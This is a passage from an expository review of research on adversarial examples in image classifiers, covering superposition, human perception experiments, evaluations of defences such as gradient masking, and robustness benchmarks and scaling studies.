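| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The overlaps in a narrow layer predict well which other classes an attack will disturb. This is partly because an attack on a two-dimensional layer can push the activations in few directions. The loss of ordinary accuracy doesn't fully explain the trend, because the correlation still rose from 0.33 to 0.80 as the layer narrowed in a ResNet-50 that kept at least 94.5 per cent accuracy at every width.

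The last column is harder to explain if interference in this layer is the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions removed most of the overlap but hardly changed accuracy under attack. The narrowest network kept about 20 per cent of its ordinary accuracy and the widest about 15 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the same figures that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with width. But attacks also seem to succeed just as easily when the final layer has little interference. Earlier layers may still store features in superposition, which this experiment didn't measure.

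Networks can also narrow their layers without an inserted bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps parameters small, in a transformer with 384-dimensional activations. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerability, whereas proponents of the fragility reading usually expect it to reduce vulnerability. These figures describe the form of the attacks but don't measure how often they succeed.

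Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and they expect superposition to dominate mainly when a network's capacity is limited. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

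### Fragile parts of familiar patterns

According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to artefacts of the dataset. A faint perturbation can imitate or erase such a part without changing the animal's overall shape.

One test used photographs filtered through robust networks. The filter should remove artefacts unrelated to the object but keep recognisable patterns, including their parts. Networks trained on perturbed images with random targets scored 21 to 23 per cent on filtered CIFAR-10 photographs and 24 to 31 per cent on a nine-class version of ImageNet, against chance rates of 10 and 11 per cent. Leaked robust features could explain some of this, but not why networks trained with fixed targets also beat chance. On CIFAR-10 the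 fixed-target networks beat it by only a few points, which is much better evidence that some non-robust features are parts of recognisable patterns than that many are.

The researchers also tested how widely networks share these patterns. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after another ordinary ResNet-50 had filtered them. It classified 79.9 per cent correctly when the filter was a network trained to withstand tiny changes with an L2 length of 1/16. Two ordinary networks may therefore use different small parts of the same dog to recognise it.

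The whiskers are only an illustration, because the experiment didn't locate any individual feature. If the interpretation is right, the phrase "patterns that people do not use" overstates the mismatch. People use whiskers to recognise a cat, but they don't change their answer when a few pixels of whisker-like texture appear on a dog.

### A storage fault shaped by data

In the toy networks, superposition fits the fragility reading well, because a wider hidden layer removes the vulnerability while the inputs and correct answers stay the same. Stevinson and colleagues therefore disagree with Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the attacker's budget. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label.

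The data still influence which features interfere. Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts developed similar overlaps, with related classes such as cat and dog closer together. But when Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained transformer to nearly 100 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the classes spread out evenly and in a different order each time. Shared overlaps between classes can't explain transfer among networks like these, though overlaps in earlier layers might.

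The relabelling experiment is the harder test for superposition. Gorton and Lewis explain its result by saying that the interfering features are useful, but they didn't test this explanation, and the readout formula gives a reason to question it. The formula adds a feature's correct value to many fragile contributions from other features, much like Goh's mixture of ear darkness and a useless pattern. If an attack toward "dog" mostly raises features unrelated to dogs, a new network trained on the attacked images should learn little about real dogs.

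The explanation works if the features that interfere with "dog" also tend to appear in pictures of dogs. The evidence is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues found that in the synthetic task, networks keep interference lowest between features that often occur together, which would make the interfering features poor evidence for the target. In their image classifiers, similar classes overlapped more, so an attack toward "dog" might add some real evidence for dogs. Repeating the relabelling experiment in the synthetic task could help settle this. Researchers could remove the part of each perturbation that changes the target's own evidence, then check whether a new network still learns anything from the rest.

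## Comparisons with human perception

The mismatch interpretation also involves a claim about people, which experiments on networks alone can't test. People might not use a fragile pattern because their eyes can't resolve it, or because their visual system detects it but gives it too little weight to change their answer.

### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A burst of random high-contrast patterns followed every photograph, and viewers pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". With so little time, they made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which made a small effect from the adversarial changes easier to measure.

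Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the researchers attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, with an L∞ budget of 32/255, and relied on the perturbations transferring to people. They had given each network an extra first layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the image. On two networks outside the ten, the upright perturbations succeeded at least 57 per cent of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of answers.

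People also did worse with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average difference in error rate of between 4 and 9 percentage points, in a first experiment that appears to use the same data. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright perturbations.

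Adversarial perturbations might mislead people simply by hiding parts of the animal in a picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures that belonged to neither of the classes viewers could choose. For example, they altered a picture of an airplane to make models classify it as a dog, then asked viewers to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an airplane shouldn't favour either answer, but viewers chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. The perturbations therefore gave them some evidence for the target. They were also large, at four or five times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and visible on the screen.

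### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether people still lean toward the network's wrong label when the perturbations are small and viewing time is unlimited. In the experiment that is hardest to explain away, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some rounds people were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Always picking the more distorted copy would help on one question and hurt on the other, so it can't explain why people leaned toward the matching copy on both.

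The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. Averaged across budgets, people's choices matched the networks' predictions 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2/255, their choices matched on 52 per cent of trials, a small but statistically reliable effect. The choices of a network not used in the attack matched on 85.3 per cent of trials.

By a rough calculation, the perturbation moved people about a twentieth as far as it moved the network. The calculation assumes that each choice compares two noisy amounts of evidence and that the noise is normally distributed. The human figure of 52 per cent then corresponds to a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and the network's 85.3 per cent to a shift of 1.05. Inattention would have brought the human figure closer to 50 per cent, but Veerabadran and colleagues thought this a minor factor.

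Two companion experiments found biases of similar size in people's choices, but each has a weakness. In one, people compared a copy of a picture made more typical of its own class with a copy made less typical, and the attack might have created this difference just by sharpening or blurring the picture. In the other, they compared a perturbation with its mirror image, which may be harder to see. In the omelette experiment, people may differ in what they take "more like a cat" to mean, since neither picture shows a cat. The networks only weakly predicted people's bias for any given photograph, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

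When 396 people compared perturbations from a transformer with those from a convolutional network, both aimed at the same class and limited to a size of 16/255, they reliably found the transformer's more convincing. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, often along edges in the original photograph. People tended to prefer the copy with stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

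### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a network's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and that its answers were sometimes surprising, then asked which label it had chosen. The first seven experiments recruited 200 people each, and the eighth recruited 400. The table gives the percentage of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, and the percentage of images on which people did so.

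| Images | Choice | People | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns that a network labels as objects | The network's label or a random one | 98 | 94 |
| The same patterns | The network's first or second choice | 91 | 71 |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, guessing the network's | 88 | 79 |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90 | 81 |
| Coloured static | Which of eight images fits a label | 81 | 100 |
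| Altered handwritten digits | Which other digit the network saw | 89 | 73 |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | The network's label or a random one | 87 | 100 |
| Computer models of objects with altered surfaces | The network's label or a random one | 83 | 78 |

These percentages make people's agreement with the network look stronger than it was. In the first row, people chose the network's label 74 per cent of the time, but the figure is 98 per cent because it counts everyone who agreed even slightly more often than chance.

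Colour alone could explain some of the agreement between people and the network. A person may match an orange-yellow blob to "bagel" rather than "pinwheel" because bagels are roughly that colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore added the second experiment, in which the alternative was the network's second choice, "pretzel" for the same blob. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) were not persuaded. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they found that agreement varied widely between people and between images, and that much of it came from educated guesses based on superficial features and a short list of options. When they controlled for the choice of images, the options and the method of attack, agreement fell to near chance.

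Whichever side is right, the experiments provide little evidence about faint perturbations. The abstract patterns and the static never showed a recognisable object, and the altered digits had up to 14 per cent of their pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda. They attributed this to the limits of the eye, because the change is often too small to alter any pixel value on a monitor. Since the pattern in such an image never reaches viewers, the image can't be used to study how they weigh it.

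### Leaning and being fooled

A person can lean toward a wrong label without giving it as an answer. Suppose a photograph of an omelette gives a viewer 10 units of evidence for "omelette", and a perturbation adds 0.1 for "cat". If the viewer has to pick the more cat-like of two copies, the 10 units cancel out because both copies share them, so the 0.1 can tip the choice. A viewer who only has to name the picture will still say "omelette", which leads by 9.9. Consistent with this, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors when classifying single altered images, even at 16/255. Zhou and Firestone drew a similar distinction between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An image classifier's output can't capture this difference, because the classifier must always return a label.

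Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that people have no true adversarial examples. This is automatically true under the strict definition, which requires an adversarial example to leave people's answer unchanged, so they judge errors against the label of the original photograph instead. By changing each pixel value in a picture of bananas by at most 1 per cent of its range, they made an ordinary ResNet-50 classify it as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their *crocodile conjecture* is that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile. They reason that people recognise objects mainly by shape, which tiny changes can't alter much.

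They also described an experiment that would prove them wrong. Viewers would see the altered images of bananas in the centre of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The study by Elsayed and colleagues did not meet these conditions. It used shorter exposures, images that extended far into peripheral vision, and pairs of similar classes, such as spider and snake. Viewers' baseline accuracy was only about 75 per cent. The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used unrelated classes and unlimited time, but never offered the correct label as an option.

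The conjecture fits all the human responses in these experiments, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. All the attacks on people were transferred from networks, and transferred attacks can fail even against a vulnerable target. For example, attacks that Springer and colleagues computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never worked on CLIP, although CLIP models are easily fooled by attackers who can compute their gradients. A fair test of human immunity would need an attack adapted to the human visual system.

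### Attacking neurons in a monkey

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) adapted an adversarial attack to part of a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. This region's role is loosely similar to that of a neural network's second-to-last layer.

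The researchers started from an adversarially trained network with an extra output layer that predicted each site's response. They ran PGD on this model, showed the monkey each altered image for 100 milliseconds, and retrained the model on the recorded responses. They repeated this cycle over six days. At the smallest perturbation budget, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

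To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided the largest change in response by the site's normal range:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\underset{x\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images. A value of 1 means the attack changes the response by as much as it typically varies between ordinary images. The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true difference from the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because an attack through an imperfect model gives only a lower bound on the neurons' sensitivity.

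Even an L2 budget of 1, less than the 1.73 needed to turn a single pixel from black to white, changed the neurons' responses. When 50 people tried to tell images altered this little from the originals, they were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a budget of 10, altered versions of pictures that normally produced a weak response drove the neurons to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories the neurons responded to most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like those categories.

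A change too faint for people to notice can affect neurons at a late stage of visual processing, at least in one monkey. Guo and colleagues saw two ways to reconcile this with stable perception. The brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons, or perception may be less stable than researchers had thought.

### Changing what people see

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested the second possibility on people. The researchers showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories from restricted ImageNet. They computed the perturbations on ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, with L2 budgets of up to 30. Random noise with an L2 norm that large doesn't stop people from recognising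 objects.

Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With a budget of 30, perturbations from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90 per cent of people's answers. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance. Showing the image for 800 milliseconds instead of 100 made little difference, so hurried viewing doesn't explain the effect. The targeted attacks worked about as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55 per cent), and better on pure noise (70 per cent).

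The budget of 30 in this experiment is too large for the altered images to count as adversarial examples in the strict sense. Each image has 150,528 values, and spreading the change evenly over them would move each value by about 20 steps out of 255. Guo and colleagues cite a warning by Tramèr and colleagues that with an L2 budget above 20, an attacker can fool people simply by pasting in a picture of the target. The typical distances between photographs reported by Gaziv and colleagues support this warning. A budget of 30 would be enough to replace about 5 per cent of an image, a square of roughly 52 by 52 pixels, with part of another photograph.

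As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended a photograph of the target category into the whole image within the same perturbation limit, which had no effect. Blending spreads the change thinly, so this control doesn't fully address the warning about pasting. But a small pasted frog would leave the original dog clearly visible and probably wouldn't change 90 per cent of answers.

The comparison between the two networks matters more than the size of the budget, because both attacks could use the same budget on the same photographs and only the perturbations made against the robust network changed what people saw. When the network and the viewer both call an altered dog a frog, the network has made no error by human standards. Adversarial training had therefore shifted the network's sensitivity toward changes that people also treat as changes of category. The mismatch reading predicts this shift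 if adversarial training removes fragile patterns that people ignore. The fragility reading is also consistent with the result, since a smoother network would have fewer meaningless directions for an attack to follow.

Robust networks match human perception only partly. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to make people err as often as a second robust network did. Training with a budget of 1 gave a poorer match with people, while a budget of 10 gave perturbations that disrupted people's answers less at any given strength. Wichmann and Geirhos add that adversarially trained networks do particularly badly on rotated or low-contrast images, which people handle well.

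### Images that only a network recognises

Researchers can also look for the opposite of an adversarial example, a large change to an image that doesn't affect the output. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) does this with *model metamers*, images that differ from a natural image but produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. The search resembles the one Ilyas and colleagues used to filter images, except that it starts from random noise. Activations that match at one stage also match at every later stage, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original.

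For the toy cat-and-dog classifier, a plain grey image with the faint pattern $u$ at +5 would be a metamer of a cat. The classifier would label it "cat", but a person would see no animal.

Feather and colleagues asked 22 people to sort metamers from five ImageNet networks into 16 categories. People could usually recognise metamers from early stages, but those from the latest stages often looked like noise, and recognition fell almost to chance. The same happened when 21 people saw metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets, and when 20 people heard metamers of recorded speech and tried to identify a word from 793 options. The result was also the same for networks trained without labels.

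A network's metamers count as a mismatch because they keep everything the network needs for its answer but lose what people need to recognise them. A metamer is usually far from the original image, so this failure has nothing to do with small changes to the image. Some changes to a network made its metamers easier for people to recognise without making the network more robust, so reducing one difference from human perception doesn't necessarily reduce the other.

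Metamers, images generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image, are weaker evidence that the network uses patterns that predict labels. A search that starts from noise and may change every pixel can exploit quirks of one network, as Nakkiran's attack did. People recognised a network's metamers best when other networks recognised them too, so much of what people can't recognise in a metamer is also unrecognisable to other networks. Feather and colleagues attribute this to *invariances* (changes that don't affect the activations) peculiar to each model. They could build metamers only for networks, because nobody can record a human visual system in enough detail. *MAME* describes a method that searches for metamers with feedback from human viewers instead.

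A network can also ignore a small change that matters to people, as with the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. Adversarial training can cause this error if the budget is too large. A stroke of nine pixels, drawn in white on black, has an L2 length of 3 and may be enough to turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. A network trained to keep its answer under every change of that length would still have to call the digit a 1. That answer would be scored as correct when measuring robust accuracy, because every altered image within the budget keeps the original image's label.

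### Different features or different weights

People may differ from a network because they lack a feature it uses, or because they have the feature but give it much less weight. Both seem to happen, with different patterns.

People's lean of two percentage points toward the target class, under the faint perturbations that ordinary attacks produce, suggests that they share a feature with the model but give it very little weight. They might instead be responding only to robust evidence, such as a few faint edges that resemble a cat's outline. Goh showed that perturbed images can contain a little robust evidence for the target class, and people's preference for perturbations with more edges fits this explanation. Experimenters could test it by comparing perturbations with equal robust evidence but different amounts of fragile evidence, and checking whether people's lean changes.

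In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations made with an ordinary network barely affected people, even at a budget of 30. This seems to contradict the idea that people lean towards the category a perturbation targets. But viewers in that study could always choose the correct category, so slight evidence for another would rarely change their answers. The perturbations also came from a single network, whereas Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks behind an artificial retina, and Veerabadran and colleagues also attacked a group. Attacking a group tends to produce patterns that many networks share. The results are compatible if people respond weakly to some of these shared patterns and not at all to patterns specific to one network.

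People can't see other patterns under normal conditions. Networks can classify photographs by fine detail that looks like plain grey to a person, and people couldn't use that detail even if they weighted visual features differently. Differences like these may help explain why people and networks find different images difficult. Wichmann and Geirhos report a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people, in which even the best networks agreed with people about which images were hard only half as well as people agreed with each other.

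People and networks differ most clearly in how much weight they give to texture, although people see it perfectly well. In a study by Geirhos and colleagues, people shown pictures that combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant nearly always answered "cat", even though each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds. Networks trained on ImageNet went by the texture in 57 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on their design. In a study by Malhotra and colleagues, people kept relying on shape even when learning new objects for which texture was the better guide, while the networks did not.

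## Trials of defences

If adversarial examples result from model fragility, engineers should improve the fit with more training images, a smoother function or a decision boundary further from the data. If they result from a mismatch between learned and human features, engineers have to change which features the network learns, through adversarial training or by building in a preference found in human vision, and should expect to lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

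Improving a model's fit has done little on its own to prevent adversarial examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation helped only against very small changes to the input. Ordinary training on far more data hasn't solved the problem either. CLIP models learned from at least hundreds of millions of captioned images, but *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) includes CLIP among the models that attackers can fool.

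More training data doesn't guarantee resistance even to ordinary blur and noise. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and about 22 billion items. On a standard set of corrupted photographs, one model trained on 22 billion items failed 37.5 per cent of the time, nearly as often as a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million (39.3 per cent). Among four models trained on the same 142 million images, failure rates ranged from 28.3 per cent for the smallest model to 9.6 per cent for the largest. The models also differ in design and training method, so these figures can't isolate the effect of data.

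### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD needs a gradient that leads toward errors, and a defence can remove this gradient without removing the errors. Researchers call this problem *gradient masking*. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it. But changing every value by 8 still pushes about a quarter of them across a rounding threshold. An attacker can look for a harmful change on a copy of the network without the rounding, then apply it to the defended network. Random noise in the network can also cause gradient masking, and so can extreme confidence, as in some of the networks trained on filtered images.

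Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write that attackers eventually broke every defence supported only by test results, except those based on adversarial training. They also accept two approaches that come with mathematical guarantees. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described the pattern in 2018, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Attackers still use their technique of averaging the gradient over many random draws against defences that rely on randomness.

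### A defence modelled on the eye

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a version of the mismatch reading. A person sees an object as a stream of views that shift and blur as the eyes move, whereas a network learns from fixed, labelled images. They suspected that this difference leaves gaps between how people and networks classify images, which an attacker can exploit. They therefore gave the network each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour.

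Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as "car", classifiers fitted to earlier layers still mostly output "dog". If the layers' scores were averaged, an attacker could change the prediction by fooling one layer very strongly. Suppose nine layers give "dog" 5 points and "car" 0, while a tenth gives "dog" 0 and "car" 50. The averages are 4.5 for "dog" and 5 for "car". They therefore combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax, which first shifts the scores so that each layer's top class scores 0, then shifts them again so that each class's best score is 0, and finally takes, for instance, the third-highest score for each class. In the example, "dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −5, so the prediction is still "dog".

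They reported about 72 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. These results were close to or above the best at the time and required no adversarial training. Changes computed against the model also tended to look like the target class, which researchers had previously seen in adversarially trained networks.

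Zhang and colleagues found strong signs of gradient masking. The loss around an image was full of spikes, mostly because of the random transformations. They also tested the original attack after altering the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60 per cent of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in per cent, on 100 test images. Each of the last three attacks adds to the one in the row above it.

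| Attack (ε = 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradient averaged over the random transformations | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack, which ran for up to 20 rounds, measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. After four rounds, the change was about 31/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected it. The table gives their corrected figures.

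With the budget properly enforced, Fort measured more than 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he called preliminary. He used a stronger model than the public one that Zhang and colleagues attacked, so his figure doesn't contradict their 13.8 per cent. With only 100 test images, the sampling error is also about 3 points. Both figures are about half the original 48 per cent or less, which means that much of the reported robustness came from a weak attack.

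Fort also argued that some of the remaining attacks succeed because they change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of classes, and the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. This is weak evidence, because he used only two pictures and the list limited the audience's choices. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like the target class.

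The case counts against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's hypothesis that a model whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people will also be robust. The mismatch reading is still consistent with the case, because a network can learn features that people recognise and still keep fragile ones that a better attack will exploit.

### The best results and their cost in accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack and restricts which models it admits, to keep out defences that only hide the gradient. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the most robust model in each category. The last column gives the average number of percentage points that robust models lose relative to an ordinary model of identical design.

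| Images and budget | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, no attack | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

These were the best results on RobustBench in July 2026, although the newest model on the list dates from 2024. A transformer outside that list is nearly as robust and loses less accuracy on unperturbed images. Wu, Song and colleagues reported in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack and 95.76 per cent without an attack.

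The top model in every row uses the filter described in *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added to networks that have already gone through adversarial training. The filter replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average, so small variations no longer reach the next layer. The best CIFAR-10 network with this filter has the same design as one that scored 73.71 per cent without it, and their ordinary accuracy is practically the same. The fragility reading would predict that a repair could add a point or two of robustness with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, although the small variations might also have carried weak evidence about the class.

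The loss of accuracy in robust models fits the mismatch reading better. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, none scored more than 0.4 points above the ordinary model, and most scored well below it. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, where the classes are more alike and fine detail should matter more. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data could also explain the larger loss.

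The size of the loss in ordinary accuracy is uncertain. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models, and some came from training recipes that newer ones have surpassed. More than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models for the L∞ budget also used additional training data. Both problems could make the true loss larger than the table suggests. The loss has shrunk over time, however. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) estimated that adversarial training lowered a transformer's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by about ten points. Between 2019 and 2024, the average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 to 77.4 per cent.

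Some of the accuracy that engineers give up doesn't buy any robustness. Many of these models use a training loss called TRADES, which has an explicit setting for the exchange:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output $f(x)$ from its output on the unaltered image, and β sets the weight of this term. In the usual account, a larger β lowers ordinary accuracy and raises robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, however, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.1 per cent, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3 per cent and was 70.7 per cent at β = 6.

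Starting with ordinary training and switching to adversarial training later may also reduce the computation needed. *Ignition Phase* proposes this order and reports equal or better robustness, better ordinary accuracy and 8 to 25 per cent less training computation. The paper argues from the mismatch reading, but a simple version of that reading would count against the method, since ordinary training teaches the network the features that adversarial training must then remove.

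### How far scaling can go

Adversarial training is expensive. With ten attack steps per image, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further computation could take it. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images produced by image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

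$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and β is an exponent, unrelated to the TRADES setting of the same name. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. $E'$ is what would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. $B'$ and $E'$ also depend on how closely the artificial images match real ones, measured by a standard distance that is zero for a perfect match.

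Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic terms of the formula to 40 training runs on images from the best generator. They then fitted the effect of image quality to runs on three other image sets, and the formula predicted the losses on two held-back sets. With perfect images, the formula gives a loss of 0.53 after $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and 0.48 of that would remain however much computation was added. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90 per cent.

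The formula was useful for short extrapolations. It implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by about a percentage point using the same computation. A larger run then reached 73.71 per cent. Predictions about the plateau are much less certain. Reaching human-level performance would take an estimated $10^{30}$ operations, close to a billion times as many as the best run used. The formula also includes a constant that no amount of scaling can reduce. Its fitted value could have been near zero but wasn't, though small errors in the curve matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. A second formula with a different shape gave a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48. Both formulas describe one family of convolutional networks under one training method, so a better method could have a different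 limit.

### When people make the same mistakes

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy levels off below 100 per cent because some attacked images no longer show their original class. They asked three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. The three people were right on about 64 per cent. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 per cent.

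That figure is close to the predicted plateau, but the comparison is weak. Only three people, all from the research team, took part, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 easier images. Some of their errors also had nothing to do with the attack, because CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and sometimes hard to recognise. Their accuracy was about 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they misread between 11 and 15 per cent of the originals. By this rough calculation, three or four of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without an attack.

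The two estimates also concern different images. People saw attacks on a network with 74 per cent robust accuracy, whereas the plateau describes future networks, which an attacker would target with different changes. Perturbations made against robust networks affect people more than those made against ordinary ones, so human accuracy might be lower on images made to attack those future networks, and the agreement at 90 per cent could be a coincidence.

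The individual images are better evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this fairly generous standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Images like these, such as an attacked horse that no longer looked like a horse to them, aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense.

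Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. The network, one of the most robust available, still misclassified 1,902 images that people could read (19 per cent of the original test set). Invalid images therefore account for only a minority of its failures.

### Whether more data favours the fragility reading

The record robust accuracies of the past few years came largely from more data and computation, which seems to support the fragility reading. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of data most directly. They trained the same transformer adversarially, first on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images alone and then on mixtures with 50 million generated ones. With nine generated images for every original one, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 56.9 to 73.8 per cent, and ordinary accuracy from 77.2 to 94.4 per cent.

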